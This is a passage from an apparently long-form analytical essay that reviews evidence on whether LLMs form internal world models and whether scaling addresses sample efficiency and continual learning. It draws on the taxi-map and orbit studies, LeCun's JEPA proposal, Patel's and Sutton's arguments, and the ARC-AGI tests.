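Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The best network, trained on random walks, met this condition for only about half of the states tested. A network trained on shortest paths met it for 10%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the best network's routes, it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also forced the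 shortest-path network into detours by making it take the legal turn it rated least likely at one step in ten, which cut the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 6%.

This study is no longer good evidence that the best network's internal picture of the city is nonsense, although Transformer still cites it as evidence against such networks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internals and found an accurate map. They could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to another corner, the network chose the right move from the new corner in 93% of 200 test scenes, and in none without the edit. They also found an internal signal that acts as a compass pointing towards the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but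 made the network much worse at reaching distant places.

The bad directions come from losing track of position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current corner weakens, the network can mistake another corner for it and send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. Such positions make up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised the score on the same-continuations test only from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position doesn't fully explain that low score.

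This resembles the noisy execution that Raju and Netrapalli blame for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. It also weakens a result about LLMs in the 2024 paper. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people but scored only 0.21 on the same-continuations test, which Vafa and colleagues took as a sign of an incoherent world model. But when Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes in the taxi network, the network had the right intersection for every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, so a low score can't show by itself that the state is missing.

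In the two networks trained on shortest paths, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections were reliably readable. Their training routes were mostly efficient ones, and they never learned most of the map. This is good evidence for a narrow form of premise 2, since what a network learned about its world depended on how varied its routes were. LLMs train on far more varied material, but nobody has measured whether it is varied enough where it matters.

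### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and decades later Isaac Newton explained why, with a law that also covers tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999), then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

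The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then gave its predictions to a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and the program found a different absurd law for each sample of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the program was given predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

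This comparison may be unfair, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The network couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions it was given, while the simple method was given the mass directly. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit, enough in principle to fix the missing constant. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and still got nonsense. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass dropped out, and those forces were wrong too. So the failure is probably real, but the test is hard, since very few people who could predict an orbit from a table of past positions would arrive at the law of gravity.

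Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to predict the missing force values. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they lacked the ability to recognise when it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025.

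The paper's method is to train a network on a few examples of a new task and test how it generalizes to the remaining cases. For Othello, the researchers assigned a random label to each board position and trained the network on 100 examples. A network that represents boards should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. Prior training on Othello didn't make the transformer better at this (0.70, against 0.71 for an untrained one), and it made the network more likely to give different boards the same label, especially when they had the same legal moves.

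Results in the appendix suggest the opposite. When the new task was a natural question about the board, such as which colour has more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. It also did better on two similar questions. Its representation of the board was therefore useful for new tasks, at least when they were natural questions about the board. Random labels are a purer test of whether the network relies primarily on the board, but few real tasks have random labels.

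### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general case that good behaviour can hide poor internal representations. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

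The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. The second learned to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and the same parts of the network produce both halves of the face. Changing a single connection opens the mouth or makes the skull wink. In the second network, each half relies on a separate patchwork of parts, and every such change distorts the picture.

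Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect that LLMs have the same problem, which is premise 2 restated as a claim about circuits. If so, a model would do well where training data is dense and badly at the edge of knowledge, where it needs to extend a principle.

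Their evidence from large models is thin, with only three trials per test, and they present it as suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean that the separate pieces had merged or that training had covered more animals. GPT-4o could replace every other item in a list of numbers, but when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence, it also changed words it should have left alone. In that task, replacing "I" with "you" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, so a person might have changed it too.

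Training also gave the skull network less pressure to find symmetry than it gives an LLM to find general rules. The network learned only one picture, which it could reproduce perfectly well by representing the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with trillions of skulls, but leave the question to later work. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests an answer for a different kind of data. Its networks learned to predict sequences produced by several independent hidden processes, and they kept a separate representation for each process even when they had plenty of room to represent them all jointly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) agrees with Kumar and colleagues about the problem but proposes a repair within ordinary training, an extra term in the loss that rewards regular representations. If the repair works on large models, developers could fix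 fracture without giving up the LLM.

### Larger models

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the internals of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders have learned how language models work inside from small networks and models with published weights. *From Tokens to States* cites a finding that Llama-2 encodes the locations of places and the dates of events in a form that a linear probe can read, and treats this encoding as an internal world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, since places near each other tend to appear in similar texts. By their definition, researchers need to do more work to show that the model learned its map rather than merely inheriting it from the input.

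Large models can also hold a representation without using it. Beckmann and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which language models learned the structure of a small world from their prompt but sometimes failed to use it when needed. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can get models to use it. If changing the prompt fixes a failure, that failure is weak evidence of a limit in the architecture.

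*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compared LLMs with an agent that had an explicit world model, giving both the same written rules. The LLMs made invalid moves, lost track of the state and did not plan far enough ahead, while the agent performed much more consistently. The paper warns against generalizing from this one controlled case. It recommends adding persistent state tracking to next-token prediction. The notes that GPT-6 Astra writes about a game's rules are one way to do this.

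### LeCun's case

LeCun proposed an alternative in the 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". In his design, an agent perceives the current state, imagines a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the outcome, and scores that outcome with a separate cost module. It then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. An LLM produces each token with a fixed amount of computation and has no separate step for trying out an action before taking it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he holds that LLMs which generate one token after another lack world models in principle.

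He still defends this. Kahn quotes him as saying at Davos in January 2026 that he can't imagine agents working without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. He said LLMs succeed because "language is easy", and pointed out that we have systems that pass the bar exam but no domestic robots.

The Othello and taxi networks refute the claim in its strongest form. Both learned only to predict the next token, and both formed a representation of the state that their predictions depend on. The taxi network even captures some of the effects of actions. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into its activations and fed it a move, the correct next intersection gained the most activation for 76.6% of streets. But this happens after the network receives the move, and these experiments don't show a network comparing several possible futures before it acts, as LeCun's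 planner would. An LLM that reasons at length can do something like this in writing, by describing what would happen under each option. Whether that counts as planning with a world model depends on how accurate the descriptions are, and LeCun would say they are not accurate enough for the physical world.

### One per cent per step

LeCun has a second argument, which he has used in talks since 2023. Suppose each step of an answer has a probability $e$ of going wrong. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, the chance that an answer of $n$ steps stays correct is

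$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. On this view, LLMs can't do long tasks however accurate each step is, because at any fixed error rate the chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose a model makes many errors on tasks it misunderstands and none on tasks it understands. If each task has 100 steps and five tasks in a hundred contain twenty errors each, the average error rate is still 1%, but 95% of the tasks are free of errors. Dependence between errors can also make things worse, as in Raju and Netrapalli's account of long lists.

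The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of recovering. As the task gets longer, its chance of being on track levels off at $0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)$, or about 91%. The taxi network recovers from errors like this on a small scale. It often mistakes its position for a similar corner where the same turns are legal, then corrects the mistake using its record of recent positions.

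A reliable check helps even more, as Majumdar's result about checkers suggests. At an error rate of 1% per line, the chance of writing the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof without a mistake would be about one in $10^{76{,}000}$. Anthropic's models completed the proof because Lean rejected the bad steps. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC Prize's games is also evidence that errors need not be fatal, since a player who has to discover the rules will make wrong moves.

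The argument still applies to work where nobody notices a mistake for a long time, such as the bookkeeper's letters to clients. Transformer writes that frontier LLMs are getting better at long tasks but often aren't reliable at them. The formula also applies to LeCun's design, because a world model that predicts 100 steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next. His planner would need to check the result of each action and adjust its plan, as an LLM agent does when it reads the output of its program.

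### Predicting the gist

LeCun's third and best argument is about the training target. As The Decoder reports from his debate with Brown, he thinks next-token prediction works for language because a vocabulary is a finite list of possibilities. Video has too many possible frames to list. Even a tiny colour image, with 3,072 numbers that can each take 256 values, has about $10^{7{,}398}$ possible versions. A network that has to make a single prediction of the pixels will tend to produce a blurred average of the possible futures, and will use much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict.

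His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Imagine a camera above the bookkeeper's desk as an invoice slides towards the edge. A pixel predictor has to draw the next frame, including the grain of the wood and the flicker of the lamp. A JEPA passes both the current frame $x$ and the next frame $y$ through an encoder $E$, which turns each into a much shorter list of numbers. A predictor $P$ then tries to get from the first list to the second, given the action $a$ if there is one. Training reduces

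$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can drop the flicker because the system doesn't have to redraw the frame. But it could also give every frame the same list of numbers, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so JEPAs need an extra mechanism to prevent this.

In a small, controlled test in the taxi study, Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one of which had also learned to predict its own next internal state. They could correctly read 94.8% of street connections from that network's map, compared with 81.9% from the other's, but its success rate on detours was only slightly higher, at 78.5% compared with 77.5%. So LeCun may well be right that predicting abstract states gives better world models. But the network still predicted tokens, so an LLM company could add the extra target without starting again.

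V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was there, is the main demonstration on real video of planning with a learned world model. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To carry out a task, it predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one whose result best matches a picture of the goal, and repeats the process with a new camera image. Using this method, robot arms picked up and placed objects they had not seen before. The publication Transformer notes that such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

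LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build world models that predict the effects of actions, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. Transformer's account of the company describes its aims but no results.

### Robots and video models from the other camp

The LLM approach has also been applied to robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, is built on a model pretrained on web text and images, and it outputs a robot's movements as tokens. In situations that its robot training hadn't covered, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor that wasn't built on such a model. Knowledge from the web therefore helped with physical tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is irrelevant to the real world. RT-2 and V-JEPA 2 were tested on different tasks, so their success rates can't show which approach is better. Neither can clear a dinner table in an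 unfamiliar house. The absence of domestic robots, which LeCun cites against LLMs, counts just as much against every other method tried so far.

Video generators give LeCun's argument about pixels more support. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a realistic scene that an agent can move through. According to Transformer, the scenes last only a few minutes and allow little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which builds a similar system, says that such models produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city that looks flawless from above stops being coherent when someone drives through it. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, meaning that they are at an early stage and will improve with much more data. LeCun rejects the same bet on scale for language.

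## Learning from little data and learning after training

According to premise 4, extending the same recipe won't supply the missing abilities. Besides a world model, critics most often name learning from little data (sample efficiency) and continuing to learn after training (continual learning). The two are connected because a model that learns on the job has to learn from the little data a single job produces. The bookkeeper's model, for example, would have to learn from perhaps a dozen replies how to write better letters to the client who always pays late.

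### Words heard and tokens read

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 210 million words. Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times a person's total, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, which lowers these ratios by roughly a quarter.)

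*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay that mostly takes the other side, starts from similar numbers. It estimates that a 12-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words, and lists open models trained on between 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) and 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout). The essay calls this a gap of about four orders of magnitude, but the ratios are 148,000 and 400,000, both more than five orders of magnitude.

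These ratios compare learners who end up knowing different things. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can answer questions about both Hungarian tax law and organic chemistry, which no 12-year-old can do. It would be fairer to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

In the BabyLM Challenge, held since 2023, teams train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track, and compete mainly on tests of syntax (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some entries in the 100-million-word track beat the best methods of earlier years. Differences in computation didn't fully explain which entries did well, so some of the gain came from better methods. Presenting the text in order of difficulty has helped little. *BabyLM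 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round. Even a perfect score on syntax wouldn't show that a model could learn what a 13-year-old knows about money or friendship from the same words.

### What a child sees

LeCun thinks counting words misses most of what a child learns from. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. That gives $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ bytes. He estimated an LLM's training text at $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so the child has taken in about 58 times as much data.

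By mid-2026, LeCun's own figures no longer showed a data advantage. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun now says that all the text on the internet comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much data as a four-year-old has seen.

The new figures are better supported. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites measurements on guinea-pig retinas which suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, whereas LeCun's first calculation assumed 10 bytes. With a million fibres per eye, and a factor of 1.2 for a second eye that sees nearly the same scene, a child receives 1.5 megabytes a second, or $8.6 \times 10^{13}$ bytes by the age of four. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each come to $8 \times 10^{13}$ bytes.

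LeCun's comparison and Patel's are in tension. Children learn from very little data if only words count, as in Patel's comparison, but they use about as much data as an LLM if images count too, as in LeCun's. LeCun's argument is therefore about which data to use. A critic who makes both comparisons in the same speech should explain how they fit together.

Patel replies to the argument from vision by saying that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* guesses that vision makes up over 99% of the data reaching the brain. On that guess, a blind four-year-old has taken in about a hundredth as many bytes as Llama 4 Scout. The remaining gap in bytes is therefore closer to a hundredfold than to a hundred-thousandfold. This figure is very rough, since a byte of touch may be much more or less useful to a learner than a byte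 of text.

### What evolution supplies

Another reply to the word count is that evolution has already trained the child. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) Patel guesses that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, which take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each, over 13,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained network. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good internal reward signals, such as curiosity and pain.

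But useful prior knowledge can be very compact. A tendency to assume that objects still exist when they are out of sight might take few bits to encode and save a child many examples. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. The time players needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment shows how much of their speed came from prior knowledge, but it can't separate what they inherited from what they had learned since birth.

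In driving, the ratio of machine to human practice depends heavily on when one starts counting the human's. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, or over 300,000 times as much. If the teenager's 16 years of waking life count as practice at seeing and moving, the ratio drops to about 70. Patel claims that a gap of three or four orders of magnitude remains even then. That is true of Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, but Waymo gets close to that gap only if its billions of simulated miles are included.

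The researcher Steven Byrnes, in a comment on that essay, accepts that the teenager's earlier life should count. But he says no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo did. The essay's author answers that the car's computer is part of the problem. Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion parameters, while a brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, so Byrnes's claim has not yet been disproved.

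Patel has a better argument, about the skills a model learns after pretraining. By then the model has its background knowledge, so the head start that humans get from evolution and childhood no longer explains why it needs more data. Yet for each new skill, labs hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

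### How much of the gap scale can close

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a large enough model would need no more data than a person. Hoffmann's formula sets a limit on this. When a lab divides its computation optimally between parameters and data, the two reducible terms satisfy $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$. Now let the network grow without limit, so that the first term vanishes, and reduce the data to $D'$ until the loss is back where it was. The saving is

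$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

which is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with Epoch AI's re-fit. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether.

The formula assumes a fixed training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best method when data is scarce and computation is unlimited. They reused the same text repeatedly, penalised large parameters more heavily to limit memorisation, enlarged the networks and combined the predictions of several. With 200 million tokens, close to Patel's total for a person, this method needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. In a separate test of further training on mathematics, data efficiency rose 17.5-fold. These gains are large for the field but far smaller than a ratio of 100,000.

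Labs may not need to close the gap in sample efficiency because, as Patel concedes, they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Even if a model has to train on every public program on GitHub before it can write one, it can then do the work of a great many programmers. Under an economic definition of AGI, sample efficiency matters mainly for work where examples are scarce.

Suitable training tasks can be scarce even when a machine can check the answers. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel asks why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code, although it is easy to check whether an order went through. His explanation is that a lab can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task on identical machines, but can't send a thousand bots through Amazon's checkout. Labs can get round this by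 building replicas of websites, but they can't replicate a court case or an election, where the result comes once, months later, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered.

### Learning inside the context window

A trained model needs far fewer examples to learn something new than it did in pretraining. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a frontier LLM can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. The model does this without changing its parameters, by using the examples in its context (the text it is working from) to change how it processes what comes next. Those who expect scaling to succeed see pretraining as a one-time step that makes this quick learning possible, and they compare human learning with this quick learning rather than with pretraining.

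Patel explains why the two kinds of learning differ so much, using Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model has 70 billion 16-bit parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.075 bits of storage per token. While in use, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context, 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage space rather than information learned, since a token can carry only about 17 bits. But it shows why the model retains details from its context better than details from its training data.

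It also shows how much memory long contexts need. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, and Patel considers whether a context could hold those six months. At 2,000 words an hour and 40 hours a week, six months come to about 2 million words, roughly what Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in. At Llama's rate, the working data for one such employee would fill 680 gigabytes. If the context also included video of the office, at about a million tokens an hour, it would need 340 terabytes. Newer designs compress this data, so the actual total would be smaller, but it still grows with every hour of experience.

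Training on long contexts may also cause models to store less knowledge. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue that training does less to make a model store information it can look up in its context. They trained small models on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only how much text the model could see at once. Scores on questions answered from memory peaked at a context length of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3 models on exam questions accompanied by documents. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test supplied helpful ones, and worse when it supplied none or misleading ones. The largest model in the first experiment had only 750 million parameters, so the effect could be quite different in frontier models.

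### Why developers freeze the parameters

The obvious alternative is to keep updating the parameters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses old skills when it trains on something new. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that it still affects LLMs.

A program with two parameters can show why training on new data can damage what a model learned earlier. Suppose it predicts how many days a client takes to pay by adding one number if the client is a business and another if the client is abroad. Foreign businesses take 30 days, and after training on them both numbers are 15. The program then trains only on domestic businesses, which take 45 days. This raises the first number to 45 and doesn't change the second. The program now predicts 60 days for foreign businesses, although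 they still take 30. The numbers 45 and −15 would fit both groups, but the program would find them only by training on both.

Labs mix old data with new when they update a model. They also commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. The publication Transformer compares these extra parameters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. A good reason not to let a public chatbot learn from every conversation is that malicious users would teach it harmful things.

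### Sutton's objection

Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, that frozen parameters result from a more basic flaw in how LLMs learn. An LLM learns what a person did in a given situation, he said, but never finds out what happens if it does something itself. It has no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to correct itself against. If a user replies unexpectedly, the model may respond sensibly, but its parameters don't change.

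Sutton also appeals to what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. On this view, the system has to learn some things as it works, such as what a particular client likes, which is premise 3 applied to a single workplace.

With Silver, he described the alternative in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). Their agents would learn from one long stream of actions and observations, with rewards that come from the environment instead of from human raters. If a reward takes months to arrive, the agent uses a value function, a learned prediction $V(s)$ of how well things will turn out from situation $s$. After each step to a new situation $s'$ with immediate reward $r$, it computes

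$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

and strengthens the action if $\delta$ is positive. The bookkeeper's agent wouldn't have to wait for the late payer's money. A friendly reply would raise its estimate of being paid, and this would count in favour of the letter at once.

Sutton's claim about goals is the weakest part of his argument. Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives a model the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton more or less agreed, but said that mathematics is computation, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a hostile reply, accuses him of a kind of essentialism, in which LLMs can never do something because they lack something else, regardless of what they turn out to do. By Sutton's own definition, a model trained to pass programming tests has a goal during that training. His claim about consequences is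 much stronger, because it is true of a model in use. For example, when the bookkeeper's client takes offence at a letter, the network that wrote it learns nothing.

But learning from consequences is slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may take thousands or millions of tokens to yield one bit of information, pass or fail. Patel asked Sutton whether reward could carry enough information for an agent to learn a job. Sutton replied that an agent learns from everything it senses, mostly by predicting what its actions will lead to. That is a good answer in principle, but his proposal then depends on the same kind of world model that LeCun is still trying to build.

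Patel also asked why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for such an agent. Sutton said it could in principle, but that people who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and lost to methods that scale better. The record since 2024 is less clear, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 gained most of their advantage by adding trial and error to a network trained on human text.

### Employees who improve

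Patel reaches a conclusion close to Sutton's by thinking about ordinary jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that labs build economically useful skills into their models before release, and he takes this as evidence that the labs don't expect models to learn such skills on the job. He grants that it is efficient to teach a model to use a browser once, for everyone. But most jobs also require skills specific to one company, and he sees no robust way for a model to learn those.

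Others expected this problem to be solved soon. Transformer quotes Amodei saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that scaling existing systems, without any special method, would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

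The deployments that Patel knew of in June 2026 fell well short of Douglas's prediction. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates its parameters from use, but it learns only which edits people accept, and it learns this from over 400 million requests a day. Patel had seen no deployed model that learned different things for different users. Today's weight updates need more data than one user provides, although a person can learn from that amount.

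### Remedies and their results

Written notes are the cheapest way to let a model learn after training, and they have some of the clearest results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen parameters stores what it learns from verdicts on its work and from later corrections, and consults this memory on new tasks. With the memory, Mistral Large succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as with static retrieval, in which a model searches a fixed collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The agent solved 22 of 84 tasks (26%) that it had previously failed.

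Researchers are also trying to move what a model has learned from its context into its parameters. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose which of its own parameters to update, with a reward for absorbing the current text and a penalty for forgetting earlier texts. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation. Suppose the bookkeeper's model has worked all week and its context $c$ holds everything that happened. A copy without that context attempts a task $x$ and writes tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and training reduces

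$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{week}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The copy learns to write what the experienced model would have written, without memorising the week's transcript. It gets feedback on every token and needs no automatic check. But if the experienced model has drawn the wrong lesson from the week, training will make the error permanent, so Patel suggests that the user approve the week's work first. He also imagines models that "dream", building simulations of their workplace and practising in them, though he calls this much more speculative.

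Other proposals change the architecture. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own parameters when it gets surprising input, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that it can take in new information without disturbing old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably makes "the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that it would be enough.

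*Position* (2026) argues for combining these methods. The system would hold new experience first in its context, then in a long-term store of notes, and finally in its parameters, which would be updated infrequently. The human brain seems to do something similar, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the cortex absorbing them slowly. If this works, it will support the full-recipe version of the failure claim, because today's recipe lacks the last step. It will also count against the whole-lineage version, because text pretraining would still supply most of what the system knows.

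### Are notes enough?

If continual learning means lasting improvement from experience, an agent that solves 22 more tasks because of its notes has learned something. Patel disagrees. He compares learning from notes to a series of students who each try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to the next student, who has never played. He argues that none of them would become a saxophonist this way, however long the series ran.

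He is right that the saxophone is hard to teach through written notes, but much of what a bookkeeper learns is easier to write down. A successor who already knows how to write a letter needs little more than a note such as "This client pays after the second reminder and hates being phoned." A model can likewise use notes to apply skills it already has. It is doubtful that notes can give it skills that it lacks and that nobody can put into words, such as a feel for when an account looks wrong.

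One could test this by giving an agent and a new employee the same several hundred jobs from one office, with feedback after each job, and plotting their success on new jobs against the number they had already done. The new jobs would have to differ enough from earlier ones that no note contains the answer. If the agent's curve levelled off while the employee's kept rising, notes would not be enough. The evidence would be stronger if updating the same model's parameters on the same experience produced a further gain, since that would rule out the explanation that the model was simply too weak. The 62 tasks that the agent in *Learning on the Job* still failed can't settle the question, because either the limits of notes or a weak model could explain them.

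GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games suggest that written notes lose some information, since at low effort the model did far better when it kept its hidden reasoning as well as its notes. But that reasoning was also only text in the context of a model whose parameters never changed.

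## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar tasks

The games on which GPT-6 Astra kept its notes make up ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of a test that Chollet launched in 2019 to defeat memorisation. It tests premises 2 and 4 more directly than any other test does. If LLMs improve mainly by covering more cases, they should do badly on tasks that nobody has covered. If extending the recipe doesn't supply the missing abilities, they should keep doing badly as labs extend it. LLMs did do badly for about five years, and critics had good reason to cite the results.

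### A rule from a few examples

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each number is a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

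$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\2&2&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\6&6&6&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\4&4&4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The new grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&5&5&0\\0&0&5&0\\8&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In both pairs, the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The right answer is the bent shape in colour 8, with every other cell empty. A system that had only learned to turn colour 1 into colour 2 would fail here, because the new grid contains neither. Memorising old answers doesn't help either, because the next puzzle has a different rule. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle like this, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

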